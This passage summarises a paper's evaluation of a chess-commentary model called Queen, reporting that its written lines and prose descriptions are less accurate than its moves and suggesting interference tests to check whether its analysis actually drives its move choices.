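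Queen's written lines are less reliable than its moves. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move was free of mistakes 91.6% of the time, but its complete line only 68.8%. In more than a fifth of the puzzles, it recommended a good move but supported it with a faulty line. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in about a sixth.

Queen's prose has similar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol graded how accurately each model described ideas such as forks and pins, giving Queen 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61. In one of the paper's examples, Queen writes that Black's knight on f8 is still on its starting square, though Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Queen writes its analysis before it names a move, so the interference tests described for reasoning models could show whether the move comes from that analysis or mainly from Leela's activations.
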